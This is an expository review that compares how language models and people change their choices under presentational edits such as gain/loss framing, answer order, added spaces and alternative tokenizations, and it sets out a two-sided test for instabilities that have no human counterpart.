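# Language-model choice instabilities with no counterpart in human decision-making

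## What does it mean to call a model's framing effects human-like?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict how a given piece of text will continue. A model asked to choose between a safe investment and a risky one may give a different answer if the question describes the same outcomes as losses instead of gains, labels the options 1 and 2 instead of A and B, or contains an extra space. These are presentational changes, which alter how a choice is written but not the options or their consequences.

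People also change their choices under some changes in how options are presented. Psychologists have studied these framing effects for decades, and researchers who find something similar in language models often call it human-like. One shared effect is weak evidence for that label. A model that chose as people do would also have to ignore the changes that people ignore, which is harder to establish.

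### Invariance and the Asian disease problem

Invariance is the principle that equivalent presentations of a choice should lead to the same decision. Tversky and Kahneman's *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* ranks it with three other assumptions behind expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, by how hard they are to give up. Many theorists had already abandoned cancellation, the rule that a chooser should disregard any outcome that is the same whichever option they take. Some had abandoned transitivity, which forbids preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Almost nobody would give up dominance (never take an option that is worse in one respect and better in none) or invariance. Most theories do not state invariance, because a theory that treats a gamble as a list of payoffs and probabilities already assumes that two descriptions of the same list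 count as one gamble.

People's choices can change when the same options are described differently. In the best-known demonstration, the Asian disease problem, Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine an outbreak that was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between programme A, which would save 200 people, and programme B, which had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. In this group, 72 percent chose A. A second group of 155 chose between the same two programmes, relabelled C and D and described in terms of deaths. Under C, 400 people would die, and under D there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, only 22 percent chose C.

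A framing effect occurs when describing the same outcomes differently changes the choice. Tversky and Kahneman explained it with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. If we crudely approximate this with a square root, saving 200 people for certain is worth about 14 and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth about 8, so people prefer the sure programme. Describing the same outcomes as deaths changes only the reference point, but now 400 certain deaths weigh 20 and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths weighs about 16, so people prefer the gamble.

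Expertise gives people little protection against framing effects. Tversky and Kahneman report that when statistics on two lung cancer treatments gave deaths instead of survivors, the share favouring radiation over surgery rose from 18 percent to 44 percent, and the effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients. But some changes in wording make no difference to people. Tversky and Kahneman point out that listeners quickly and effortlessly recode a sentence into an abstract form that drops the difference between the active and the passive voice, though people fail to do the same with the options in a choice. A comparison with models therefore has to include both the cases where rewording affects people and the cases where it does not.

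### Bounded rationality

The usual explanation for such lapses begins with Herbert Simon, who in 1955 attacked the idea of economic man, an imaginary chooser who knows every option, foresees every consequence and can always work out which option serves him best. Hertwig and Kozyreva recount that Simon thought the resulting theory worthy of Platonic heaven but out of place on earth. He wanted to replace it with a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing power organisms really have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he later coined the phrase "bounded rationality" as shorthand for this proposal. A boundedly rational person uses rules of thumb and settles for an option that is good enough.

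Limited attention can explain framing effects. A chooser who translated every problem into a single neutral form would satisfy invariance, but translation takes attention, so people mostly accept the problem as worded. A more recent school, resource-rational analysis, treats such limits as part of the decision problem. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) summarises this school as judging an agent by how well it balances the quality of its decisions against the effort of deliberation. On that view, an occasional framing effect might be acceptable if avoiding it would take too much effort.

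Bounded rationality therefore refers to both a pattern of behaviour and its cause: limited attention, memory or computation. Some wording effects in people have a different cause. In *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) review experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, a game that pits self-interest against cooperation. Players cooperate at different rates when the moves are called "I cooperate" and "I cheat" instead of A and B. In their view, limited computation does not explain such results; people care what an act is called, especially when the name is morally charged.

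### How a model turns a prompt into a choice

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, or a space joined to a letter. From the whole sequence of tokens in the prompt, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A rule converts these scores into probabilities, and the program draws one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Experimenters usually shorten the process by asking for a one-letter answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), for example, describes portfolio A, with an expected return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percent, and portfolio B, with 12 and 20 percent, and asks for A or B only. The choice then depends on the logits of two tokens, uA and uB.

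The rule that turns logits into probabilities is the softmax. It makes the probability of each token proportional to exp(u/T), where T is the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness enters. With two admissible answers,

P(A) = exp(uA/T) / (exp(uA/T) + exp(uB/T)),

and dividing top and bottom by exp(uA/T) gives

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(-(uA - uB)/T)).

Only the difference between the logits matters. If A leads by one unit and T is 1, the model answers A 73 percent of the time; halve the temperature and the figure rises to 88 percent. As T approaches zero, the higher-scoring token always wins, by however small a margin. (A real model also leaves a sliver of probability on tokens other than A and B, which experimenters count as invalid answers or exclude.)

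Buchanan and Foster prove that the softmax rule is identical to a random utility model, in which each option has a fixed value plus a random shock and the chooser takes whichever total is larger. Economists must infer people's values from many choices, but researchers can read the logits directly in an open-weight model, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. However, a logit belongs to the token "A" at the end of one particular prompt, and treating it as the value of portfolio A is an added assumption. Every token in the prompt feeds into the calculation, including those from spacing and labels, and the softmax rule does not keep uA - uB constant when those tokens change, so a model is invariant to such changes only if it has learned to be.

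The formula also shows that a small disturbance changes choices most when the two options are nearly tied. Suppose a trivial edit lowers uA - uB by half a unit, at a temperature of 1. If the difference was 0.2 before the edit, the model goes from choosing A 55 percent of the time to 43 percent. If it was 4, the model goes from 98 percent to 97. At temperature zero, the first model switches from always choosing A to always choosing B, while the second still always chooses A.

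Above temperature zero, a model's answers to an identical prompt also vary. Researchers have to separate this sampling noise from the effect of editing the prompt. They cannot always do so by reading the logits or lowering the temperature. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had access to neither logits nor temperature control for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. With such models, the main remedy is to run each prompt repeatedly.

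### The claim at issue

Some argue that models are boundedly rational, as people are, because they show framing effects and similar lapses. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022) reported that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, rarely took the gamble in a version of the disease problem that described outcomes as lives saved, and took it more often when the prompt described them as deaths. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), Suri, Slater and colleagues gave nearly the same prompts to GPT-3's successor, GPT-3.5, and to human volunteers. After thinking of a random number between 10 and 20, people guessed on average that a bartender in Memphis owned 22.5 books; after thinking of one between 100 and 200, they guessed 80.5. The model's averages were 20.8 and 106. Since a language model doesn't fear loss or need to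 save effort, Suri and colleagues suggested that patterns in language might produce part of such effects, perhaps in people too.

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, argues that models acquired human biases when they acquired human language. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, apply Simon's term "bounded rationality" to both models and people, but they argue that models show only a partial form of the human version.

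The framing effect is large in models that answer immediately. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) offered six such models a choice between keeping a third of what was at risk (people, money, equipment or forest) for certain and gambling on keeping all or nothing. When the wording changed from gains to losses, the share of safe choices fell by 27 percentage points in the least affected model and 79 in the most affected. Tversky and Kahneman's students shifted in the same direction. By contrast, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models with 360 people in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* and found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, were largely insensitive to the frame.

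None of this establishes why models show human-like framing effects. Sun and colleagues argue that models reach human-like choices by a different mechanism than people do. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) argue in *Mimicry Without Understanding* that models copy the behaviour described in their training texts.

### A two-sided test

A chooser that shifted in a random direction whenever the wording changed would still move the same way people do on about half of all framing problems, so classic bias questions alone are poorly suited to detecting it. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) sorts models' answers into rational, human-like and neither, and finds that larger and more advanced models give more human-like answers to questions about preferences. But its questions come from experiments designed to document human biases, so the results don't show whether the same models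 also err where people do not.

A fair test should therefore check that a model's answers shift in the same direction as people's when people's answers shift, and stay the same when people's do. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) ran such a test with survey questions, using five kinds of rewording that change people's answers and three kinds of misspelling that, on earlier evidence, do not. The nine models tested, all now old, generally failed.

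Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased their original scenarios twice, keeping every number and the gain or loss wording, and the framing gap changed by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. Their student volunteers never saw the paraphrases, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the framing gap in people would have changed as much.

An instability has no human counterpart when three things are true of it:

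1. The change carries no information about the options.
2. The shift in the model's choices exceeds sampling noise.
3. People who meet the same change do not shift comparably.

A change in wording can easily add information. A player learns more about a move from the label "I cheat" than from the label "B". Even the disease problem may not keep the information constant, because "200 people will be saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated. Payne cites work by the psychologist David Mandel in which the classic effect largely disappears after accounting for how people interpret the numbers.

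A few flipped answers are weak evidence of a framing effect, because a model's answers can vary between runs of the same prompt. If a model picks each option half the time, two batches of 30 answers to the same prompt will differ by more than 25 percentage points about once in twenty comparisons. With 120 answers in each batch, that margin is still about 13 points.

The human side needs the same care, but researchers leave it to intuition most often. "Comparably" covers size as well as direction. Ge and colleagues found people considerably less sensitive to gain and loss wording than the conversational models were, so a model can share a human bias and still exaggerate it. Failing to detect a shift in people is also weaker than evidence that there is none. Chandramouli and Gernand call a gap negligible only if its whole 95 percent confidence interval lies within 10 points of zero. The students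 in their study could open up to four of seven cards with further details about the options before choosing. Among decisions made after opening four, the gap was 6 points, with an interval from -6 to 17, so the result shows neither a framing effect nor its absence. If nobody has tested a given change on people, the third condition remains open.

In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky that Bini and colleagues reuse, a person who has just received $1,000 chooses between a further $500 for certain and an even chance of a further $1,000 or nothing. Most people take the $500. A person who has just received $2,000 chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing, and most gamble. Both questions offer the same totals, $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. A model that also takes the certain option in the first question and gambles in the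 second shows a framing effect with a human counterpart.

Suppose we add a second space before the gamble in the $1,000 version, and the model's rate of gambling rises from 30 to 55 percent, measured over several hundred runs of each version. The extra space adds no information, since the lottery and its description stay the same. The rise would be too large to be sampling noise, and prospect theory couldn't explain it, because the reference point for gains and losses hasn't moved. To show that the effect has no human counterpart, we would still need to test both versions on enough people to rule out a similar rise.

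## How do people respond to changes in layout, order and spelling?

Most of the evidence on how people respond to small changes in a question's appearance or wording comes from psychologists who study reading and researchers who design surveys, few of whom were interested in risky choices. Their experiments suggest that some changes hardly affect people's understanding, though they may slow reading. Other changes alter people's answers, including some that look just as trivial.

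### Jumbled letters

People can mostly understand text with swapped letters, but they read it more slowly. In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) tested a claim, spread online in the early 2000s and falsely attributed to Cambridge researchers, that the order of letters within a word hardly matters to readers. They tracked the eye movements of 30 students reading 80 sentences in which about 40 percent of the words had two neighbouring letters swapped. The students read normal sentences at 255 words a minute. Their speed fell to 227 when the swaps were inside words ("probelm"), 189 at the end ("problme") and 163 at the beginning ("rpoblem"). They still answered comprehension questions with high accuracy, although half said there were a few words they hadn't understood.

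Replacing letters impairs reading more than swapping them. Rayner and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which reading time doubled when similar-looking letters replaced letters inside a word ("pncblem") and quadrupled when dissimilar ones replaced letters at the start ("fyoblem"). Comprehension fell in every version except the one with similar-looking letters inside the word.

This difference matters for the misspelled survey questions that Tjuatja and colleagues gave to models. Two of their three kinds of misspelling rearrange the letters inside a word but keep the first and last in place. The third occasionally replaces a letter at random. The reading experiments make it plausible that swapped letters don't change people's answers, since a reader who recovers the original sentence is answering the same question. But Rayner and colleagues measured speed and comprehension, and a reader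 who understands a badly typed question might still answer it with less care. It is therefore reasonable to infer from research on reading that typos don't change people's choices, but the inference is weaker for replaced letters than for swapped ones.

### Hard-to-read fonts

A model that receives only text gets no information about the font, so font effects in people have no exact equivalent to test in such a model. For some years psychologists believed that an ugly font could make people reason better. The evidence came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short mathematics problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one of them, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

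*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) describes the original 2007 experiment by Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre. Among 40 Princeton students, those who saw the test in a normal font solved 1.90 problems on average, and those who saw it in a hard-to-read font solved 2.45. The proposed explanation was that readers mistook difficulty in reading for difficulty in the problem and so thought harder. Three bestselling books repeated the finding.

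Meyer and colleagues pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it, for a total of 7,367 people. On average, people solved 1.43 problems in the normal font and 1.42 in the hard one, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the hard font's effect ran from 0.06 fewer problems solved to 0.05 more. The original result depended on a single problem, which 16 of 20 students solved in the hard font and 4 of 20 in the normal one. Half of a separate sample of 300 Princeton students solved it, so the normal-font group in 2007 probably did badly by chance. The hard font slowed people down slightly, from 50 seconds to 53. Meyer and colleagues found no sign that it helped more able people. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2021), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, likewise found no benefit, whatever the reader's skill with numbers.

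The evidence on framing is less settled. People tend to show smaller framing effects when they read a problem in a foreign language, and in *A hard-to-read font reduces the framing effect in a large sample*, Korn, Ries and colleagues (2017) tested whether a difficult font would do the same. Their first two experiments, with 158 and 271 people, were inconclusive. In the first, the gap between the gain and loss versions of the Asian disease problem was 25 percentage points in the easy font and 11 in the hard one. In the second, the gaps were 8 and 28. They then registered their plan in advance and gave the problem to 732 people. In the easy font, 68 percent chose the sure option under the gain wording and 36 percent under the loss wording, a gap of 32 points. In the hard font, the figures were 62 and 42, a gap of 20. The reduction was statistically significant in a one-sided test, which looks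 only for a change in the predicted direction. A font may therefore alter people's choices a little, but detecting this took a large sample, and the result needs repeating.

### The order of the answers

People also show position bias, the tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) has the largest collection of evidence, covering 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys of Americans between 1995 and 2000. Each question had two possible answers, which interviewers read in one order to about half of the respondents and in the reverse order to the rest. On average, an answer gained 2.19 percentage points when it came second instead of first.

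That average combines many questions on which order made little difference with some on which it clearly mattered. Respondents significantly favoured the last answer in 19.2 percent of the experiments and the first in 1.8 percent. If order had no effect, chance would produce about 2.5 percent of each at the usual significance threshold. The results favouring the last answer are therefore too common to be explained by chance alone, though the few favouring the first could easily be accidents.

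The usual explanation is that people save effort. Survey researchers call this satisficing, a term from Herbert Simon. A respondent leans towards accepting each answer and stops at the first one that seems acceptable. On the telephone, hearing the second answer interrupts any thought about the first, so the last one heard gets the most attention. On a page, a reader can linger over the first option, and people tend to favour options at the top of the list in written surveys. The same habit can therefore produce opposite biases in speech and in print. The written case is the right comparison for a model's position bias, and the Gallup figure is only a rough guide to how large a human order effect can be.

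If people are saving effort, order should matter more when a question takes more effort to answer. Holbrook and colleagues found larger order effects when questions were difficult to understand, especially among the least educated respondents, and when interviewers had already asked many other questions. The effects were also stronger for questions that began "Which of the following" than for those whose opening sentence sounded complete, such as "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton?" The first phrasing encourages people to wait for the whole list before they start thinking. This is bounded rationality in Simon's sense, since the errors grow with the demands on attention and memory.

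### Spacing and position on a screen

People taking web surveys also use the page layout to work out what a question means. Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad proposed in 2004 that people follow a few visual rules of thumb, such as treating the middle option as the typical one and expecting the list to start at the top or left and continue in a logical order. *Re-Examining the Middle Means Typical and the Left and Top Means First* (Höhne, Lenzner and colleagues, 2021) describes how the original experiments tested this.

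One experiment added "don't know" and "no opinion" buttons below a scale on which people judged whether something was too much, too little or about right. This moved the visual middle of the column below "about the right amount", which was still the middle of the scale in meaning. On most questions, answers shifted towards the visual middle. When a space or a line separated the two extra options from the others, the visual middle was "about the right amount" again, but more people chose "don't know" or "no opinion", perhaps because the separation drew attention to them.

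Another experiment scrambled the order of the options. The most disordered list was "it depends", "strongly agree", "strongly disagree", "agree", "disagree". People took longer to answer as the list became less logical, and more of them chose "it depends" when it was in the middle than when it was at either end.

Höhne and colleagues repeated both designs with 131 people while recording their eye movements. People looked at the options more often when the order was illogical, as the theory predicts. But the recordings did not show whether people were attending to the option in the middle of the column or the one with the middle meaning. Toepoel and Dillman, in *Words, numbers, and visual heuristics in web surveys*, varied the distance between the points on a five-point scale and found that spacing affected answers only when some of the points had no verbal label. People seem to rely on layout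 mainly when the words are unclear. This gives some reason to expect that an irregular gap between two fully described gambles would have little effect on people's choices, though rating something on a scale is a different task from choosing between gambles.

### The numbers on a rating scale

Of the seemingly trivial changes, changing the numbers printed on a scale has the largest effect. In 1988, interviewers asked 1,032 German adults to rate how successful they had been in life on an eleven-step ladder from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". The steps were numbered 0 to 10 for some people and -5 to +5 for others. Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991) report in *Rating Scales* that 34 percent chose one of the bottom six steps when the numbers ran from 0 to 10, but only 13 percent did when they ran from -5 to +5.

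The preferred explanation is that the numbers change how people interpret the words. "Not at all successful" suggests that someone has had no notable successes when it appears next to a 0, but that they have failed when it appears next to a -5. Embarrassment is another possible explanation, because few people want to give their own life a negative score. However, Schwarz and colleagues found the same pattern when students answered anonymously, and the effect was about as strong when the students rated their parents as when they rated themselves.

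A further experiment tested this with 22 students, who read that a person had rated satisfaction with their health at either 1 on a scale from 0 to 10 or -4 on a scale from -5 to +5. Both ratings are the second-lowest of 11 points. The students guessed that the person had seen a doctor 1.0 times in the past month in the first case and 2.2 times in the second. *The Numeric Values of Rating Scales* (1994) reports that the numbers also changed people's ratings of politicians, by telephone as well as by post, so the effect can occur even when people do not see the scale.

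Renumbering a rating scale doesn't meet the standard that a presentational change must carry no information about the options. People reasonably treat the numbers as a clue to what the researcher is asking, and a model whose answers shifted in the same way might be reading the question correctly. The finding doesn't apply directly to labels such as A and B or 1 and 2, which name options without measuring anything, but it is a reason not to assume that people ignore labels.

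### Agreement bias

People tend to agree with whatever statement a survey presents, a tendency called agreement bias. Tjuatja and colleagues give the example of a question about whether the United States had become more united or more divided since the coronavirus outbreak. In the neutral version, respondents choose between those two answers. In the other version, they answer yes or no to a question that begins "Wouldn't you agree" and says the country is more united. If respondents have agreement bias, more of them should say yes to the second version than choose "more united" in the first.

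People may also agree to save effort, since accepting a statement is easier than searching for reasons against it. Politeness may contribute, and the phrase "wouldn't you agree" suggests which answer the questioner expects. As Tjuatja and colleagues note, earlier research found that people who are more confident in an opinion are less likely to change their answer when the wording changes.

### Choosing and pricing

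People's preferences between the same options can change with the form of answer they are asked to give. In experiments published in 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic compared people's choices between gambles with the prices they put on each one. *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* describes the typical result, in which many people choose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one.

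Suppose the safe gamble offers a 90 percent chance of $10 and the risky one a 20 percent chance of $50. Someone who picks the safe gamble but then values it at $8 and the risky one at $12 has ranked the two gambles in opposite orders. The usual explanation is that people focus more on the prize when they set a price, because the prize is already in dollars, and more on the chance of winning when they choose.

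This is a presentational change only in a loose sense, because naming a price is a different task from choosing. It still violates invariance, broadly defined, since both tasks are supposed to reveal the same preference. To run the equivalent test on a model, researchers would ask it to price two options as well as choose between them.

### The same choice twice

Some preference reversals could be random, because people don't always repeat even a simple choice. In *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) asked people to choose from each of 50 pairs of gambles four times. Prizes ranged from £1 to £5, and some gambles carried a possible loss of £1. At the end, the computer played out one chosen gamble for real money. The researchers excluded 11 of the 166 participants who didn't reliably choose the obviously better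 gamble in three check questions, and left those questions out of the main analysis.

When the remaining participants saw the same pair again, they made the same choice 80.7 percent of the time. In an earlier experiment from 2001, which used a larger set of similar gambles, participants repeated their choice 89.8 percent of the time, but that figure compares only consecutive rounds.

Spicer and colleagues thought the surrounding questions might be making people's choices between gambles inconsistent, so they repeated some rounds in the same order and others in a different one. Order made no difference to consistency. People were more consistent when the gambles' average payoffs were further apart. With practice they also became more consistent, but their choices came no closer to maximising the average payoff, and they relied increasingly on simple rules of thumb.

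We can translate the reversal rate into the terms used for models. If a chooser picks option A with probability p each time, independently, two answers will differ with probability

p(1 - p) + (1 - p)p = 2p(1 - p).

Setting this equal to 0.193 gives a p of about 0.89. A model at temperature 1 would behave this way if one answer led the other by about 2.1 logits. But the average can conceal very different patterns, since people would reverse themselves just as often if they tossed a coin on 39 percent of the questions and always gave the same answer to the rest.

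Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, found a result closer to the second pattern. They asked people to choose between the same lotteries three times, with other questions in between, and 90 percent changed their answer to at least one question. This is a share of people, so it isn't directly comparable to the 19 percent of choices. Almost all the changes were on questions where neither lottery was clearly better.

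Agranov and Ortoleva also asked some questions three times in a row and told people in advance that they would do so. 71 percent gave different answers to the same question, and most of those who did said they had done it on purpose, often to spread their risk. At least once, 29 percent paid a small fee to have a coin flip determine their choice. Some human inconsistency is therefore deliberate, but a model that receives each prompt in a fresh conversation cannot hedge across its answers, because it has no record of the earlier ones. It is fairer to compare the model with people who are unexpectedly asked the same question again after a gap.

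These figures affect how we should read reports that a small edit flipped a model's answers. Suppose 1,000 people choose between two gambles and 600 take the first. When they choose again, 96 switch from the first gamble to the second and 96 switch the other way. About 19 percent have changed their minds, yet 600 still choose the first gamble. Survey experiments on order or layout would record no effect here, because they compare the share of each group that chooses each option. So if an edit flips 20 percent of a model's answers, comparing that figure with the 2-point order effect in telephone surveys doesn't show that the model is ten times less stable than people. We would need to know how far the model's overall shares moved, or how often people reverse themselves on the same questions, both with and without the edit.

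The table sorts the changes by how firmly researchers have shown that they affect people's answers or choices.

| Change | What people do | Effect on answers or choices |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters inside words | Read more slowly but mostly understand | No known effect |
| Replaced letters | Read much more slowly, often with poorer comprehension | No known effect, but less evidence of robustness |
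| Hard-to-read font, reasoning problems | Solve as many problems, slightly more slowly | No known effect after 17 experiments |
| Hard-to-read font, framing problems | Show a somewhat smaller framing effect in one large experiment | Small or disputed |
| Spacing and position on a screen | Sometimes drift towards the visual middle | Small or disputed |
| Order of two spoken answers | Favour the last by about 2 points on average | Established, usually small |
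| Numbers on a rating scale | Read the same words differently | Established, can be large |
| Statement to agree with instead of a neutral question | Agree more often | Established |
| Pricing instead of choosing | Often rank the same gambles in the opposite order | Established |
| No change, same gambles again | Reverse about 10 to 19 percent of choices | Established, and the baseline for the rest |

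## Why can a space or a different split into tokens change a model's choice?

Toepoel and Dillman found that uneven spacing hardly affects survey answers when every option has a verbal label. People still read the same words. A language model instead receives a list of whole numbers that a separate program, the tokenizer, produces from the prompt, and one extra space can change that list.

### How a tokenizer splits text

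*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes byte-pair encoding, the method most current models use to split text into tokens. Developers start with a large body of text and split it into bytes, the small units in which computers store text. An English letter, a punctuation mark and a space each take up one byte. A program then finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often, joins the pair into a new token, adds it to the vocabulary and repeats the process. If the entire text were "cat sat mat", the most common pair would be "a" followed by "t", so "at" would become the first new token. After many thousands of rounds on real text, common words are mostly single tokens, while rare words remain in several pieces.

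To encode a new prompt, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and makes the same joins in the same order, so identical text always produces identical tokens. It never joins one word to the next, but it usually joins a space to the word that follows. The word "cat" in the middle of a sentence is therefore a different token from "cat" at the start of a line.

Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up a vector, a list of values learned in training. *Mind the Gap* (2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1, in which "D" is token 35 and "D" with a leading space is token 423. Nothing about these numbers indicates that both tokens contain the letter D, so the model has to learn the connection from how the tokens appear in text. The vectors it learns are similar but not identical. On a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated,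 the vectors for a letter with and without a leading space score about 0.6, and those for two different letters score about 0.3.

People have no input stage equivalent to tokenization. The brain also processes text in steps and groups letters into words, but it starts from the marks on the page, so the reader's input changes only if those marks change.

### Changing the text and changing only the split

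An experimenter can change a model's tokens by changing the text, for example by adding a second space. The two versions are then different strings of characters, and people could in principle read both.

The experimenter can also split the same text into different tokens. The string " cat", with its space, is normally one token, but the vocabulary also allows a space followed by "cat", or a space, "c" and "at". A string of n characters has n - 1 places where it could be split. If every possible piece is in the vocabulary, there are 2^(n-1) ways to split the string, which makes 8 for " cat" and more than 500,000 for a string of 20 characters. The tokenizer produces only one of them, so to use another, the experimenter has to bypass it and give the model the token numbers directly.

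Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, define what an ideal model would do. Let x be a string, T(x) the set of all token sequences that spell x, and f(t) the model's output for a sequence t. The model has tokenization invariance if

f(t1) ≈ f(t2) for any t1 and t2 in T(x).

Splitting the same text differently adds no information about the options, because the words and layout are identical. People cannot encounter this change, so any effect on a model's choices that exceeds sampling noise would have no human counterpart. Zheng and colleagues print a word in their title as "No n - Ca noni cal" to suggest what an unusual split is like, but a person who sees those gaps is reading a different text. Ordinary users almost never cause such splits, which occur mainly in experiments and when developers trim or replace a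 tokenizer after training the model. Added spaces are much more common, but experiments would need to test whether people ignore them when making the same choice.

### Nearly tied options

A small change in the logits can reverse a choice between nearly tied options. Suppose option A leads option B by 0.05 logits. By the softmax formula, the model then chooses A about 51 times in 100 at temperature 1. If an extra space puts B ahead by 0.05 instead, the model chooses A about 49 times in 100, and an experimenter would need about 6,300 runs of each version of the prompt to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At temperature zero, the same change switches every answer from A to B.

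A reversal at temperature zero therefore shows that the difference between the logits changed sign, but not how far it moved. The model may have been almost indifferent, or it may have strongly favoured A until the space appeared. If the logits are unavailable, the experimenter can improve option A a little at a time until the model chooses it again. The space made little difference if one cent is enough, but it changed the model's valuation substantially if it takes ten euros.

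The most direct example of a space reversing a choice comes from *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025), which measured how much money models require before they accept an inconvenience, such as a longer wait, on a user's behalf. While debugging their program, the researchers accidentally found an offer that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted, but rejected after they changed a single white space in the prompt, even at temperature zero.

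This is one case, found by chance, so it shows that such reversals occur but not how often. The two answers may also have been nearly tied. Most of the models that Cedro and colleagues tested switched from rejecting offers to accepting them within a narrow range of payments, and a very small disturbance could reverse the answer to an offer in that range. Estimating the lowest acceptable payment with and without the space would show how much the space changed it. Running both prompts repeatedly would also help, because answers from models that run on a company's servers can vary a little even at temperature zero.

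### The space before an answer letter

*Mind the Gap* provides more systematic evidence, though on factual questions. Researchers often end a multiple-choice prompt with "Answer:" and compare the logits of the tokens for A, B, C and D. They can include the space after the colon in the prompt and compare the plain letters, or leave it out and compare the tokens that combine a space with a letter. The full text is "Answer: D" in both cases, so only the split into tokens differs. Published experiments have used both conventions.

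The experiment tested 15 open-weight models on MMLU, a test of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. Every model scored higher when the space was part of the letter token. The gains were small, from 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points, but enough to change the ranking. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3 percent to 81.9 when the space was in the prompt, but Qwen led by 83.2 to 82.6 when the space was in the letter token. A plausible reason for the gains is that the tokenizer normally joins the space to the letter, so a prompt that ends in a bare space creates a token sequence that was rare in training.

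The largest gain was 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B. In the detailed results of *Mind the Gap*, this gain is on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The model's score there rose from 63.3 to 75.0 percent. The paper's discussion instead reports the gain on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, but the detailed results show a rise from 76.7 to 78.0 percent on that test.

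The effect disappears when the options are numbered instead of lettered. The smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts), scored 62.2 percent under both conventions when the options were 1 to 4. Its tokenizer always separates a space from the digit after it, so the model receives the same tokens either way. With lettered options, the difference between the conventions shrank to half a percentage point and was no longer statistically significant when the same model worked through each question before answering.

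All of these questions have right answers, so the results do not measure preferences. Reading the answer from the next token is also a source of error. But the same problem arises in any experiment that treats the logits of "A" and "B" as the values of two options, as Buchanan and Foster do with investment portfolios. The experimenter has to decide whether to read the token for "A" with or without a leading space, and the two tokens might give different values.

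### Added spaces and unusual separators

An average score can hide most of the effect of an added space. In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) gave GPT-3.5 eleven tasks, such as deciding whether a post was sarcastic or a comment was toxic. They set the temperature to zero and compared 11,000 answers before and after small edits to the prompt. Adding a single space at the start or end of the prompt changed more than 500 answers, about 5 percent. Accuracy fell only from 78.6 percent to 78.5 with a space at the start and 78.4 with one at the end. Since a tenth of a point is only about 11 answers in 11,000, most of the changes must have cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another.

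Salinas and Morstatter could not run the same comparison on Llama 2 because its software removes spaces from the start and end of a prompt, so the tokens were identical in both versions. Removing these spaces is a simple fix for stray spaces at the edges of a prompt, but it leaves a doubled space in the middle unchanged.

Two years later, *perturber* (Tran, 2026) reported the same kind of reversal from a doubled space. Tran's software makes one small edit at a time. The examples are school science questions, and the edits change only the question, not the answer options. In several of them, a doubled space turned a right answer into a wrong one. Tran chose these cases as illustrations, so they do not show how often this happens. Another edit, which swaps easily confused words such as "their" and "there", changed about fifty of each model's answers but left its accuracy almost the same.

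Tran describes such edits as leaving the text the same to a human reader. That is plausible for a doubled space, but the evidence comes from another language model, which classified pairs of texts by whether they had the same meaning. It classified all the layout and padding edits as preserving meaning, but the test used only six original texts. No people took part, and recognising that two questions mean the same thing is a different task from giving the same answer to both.

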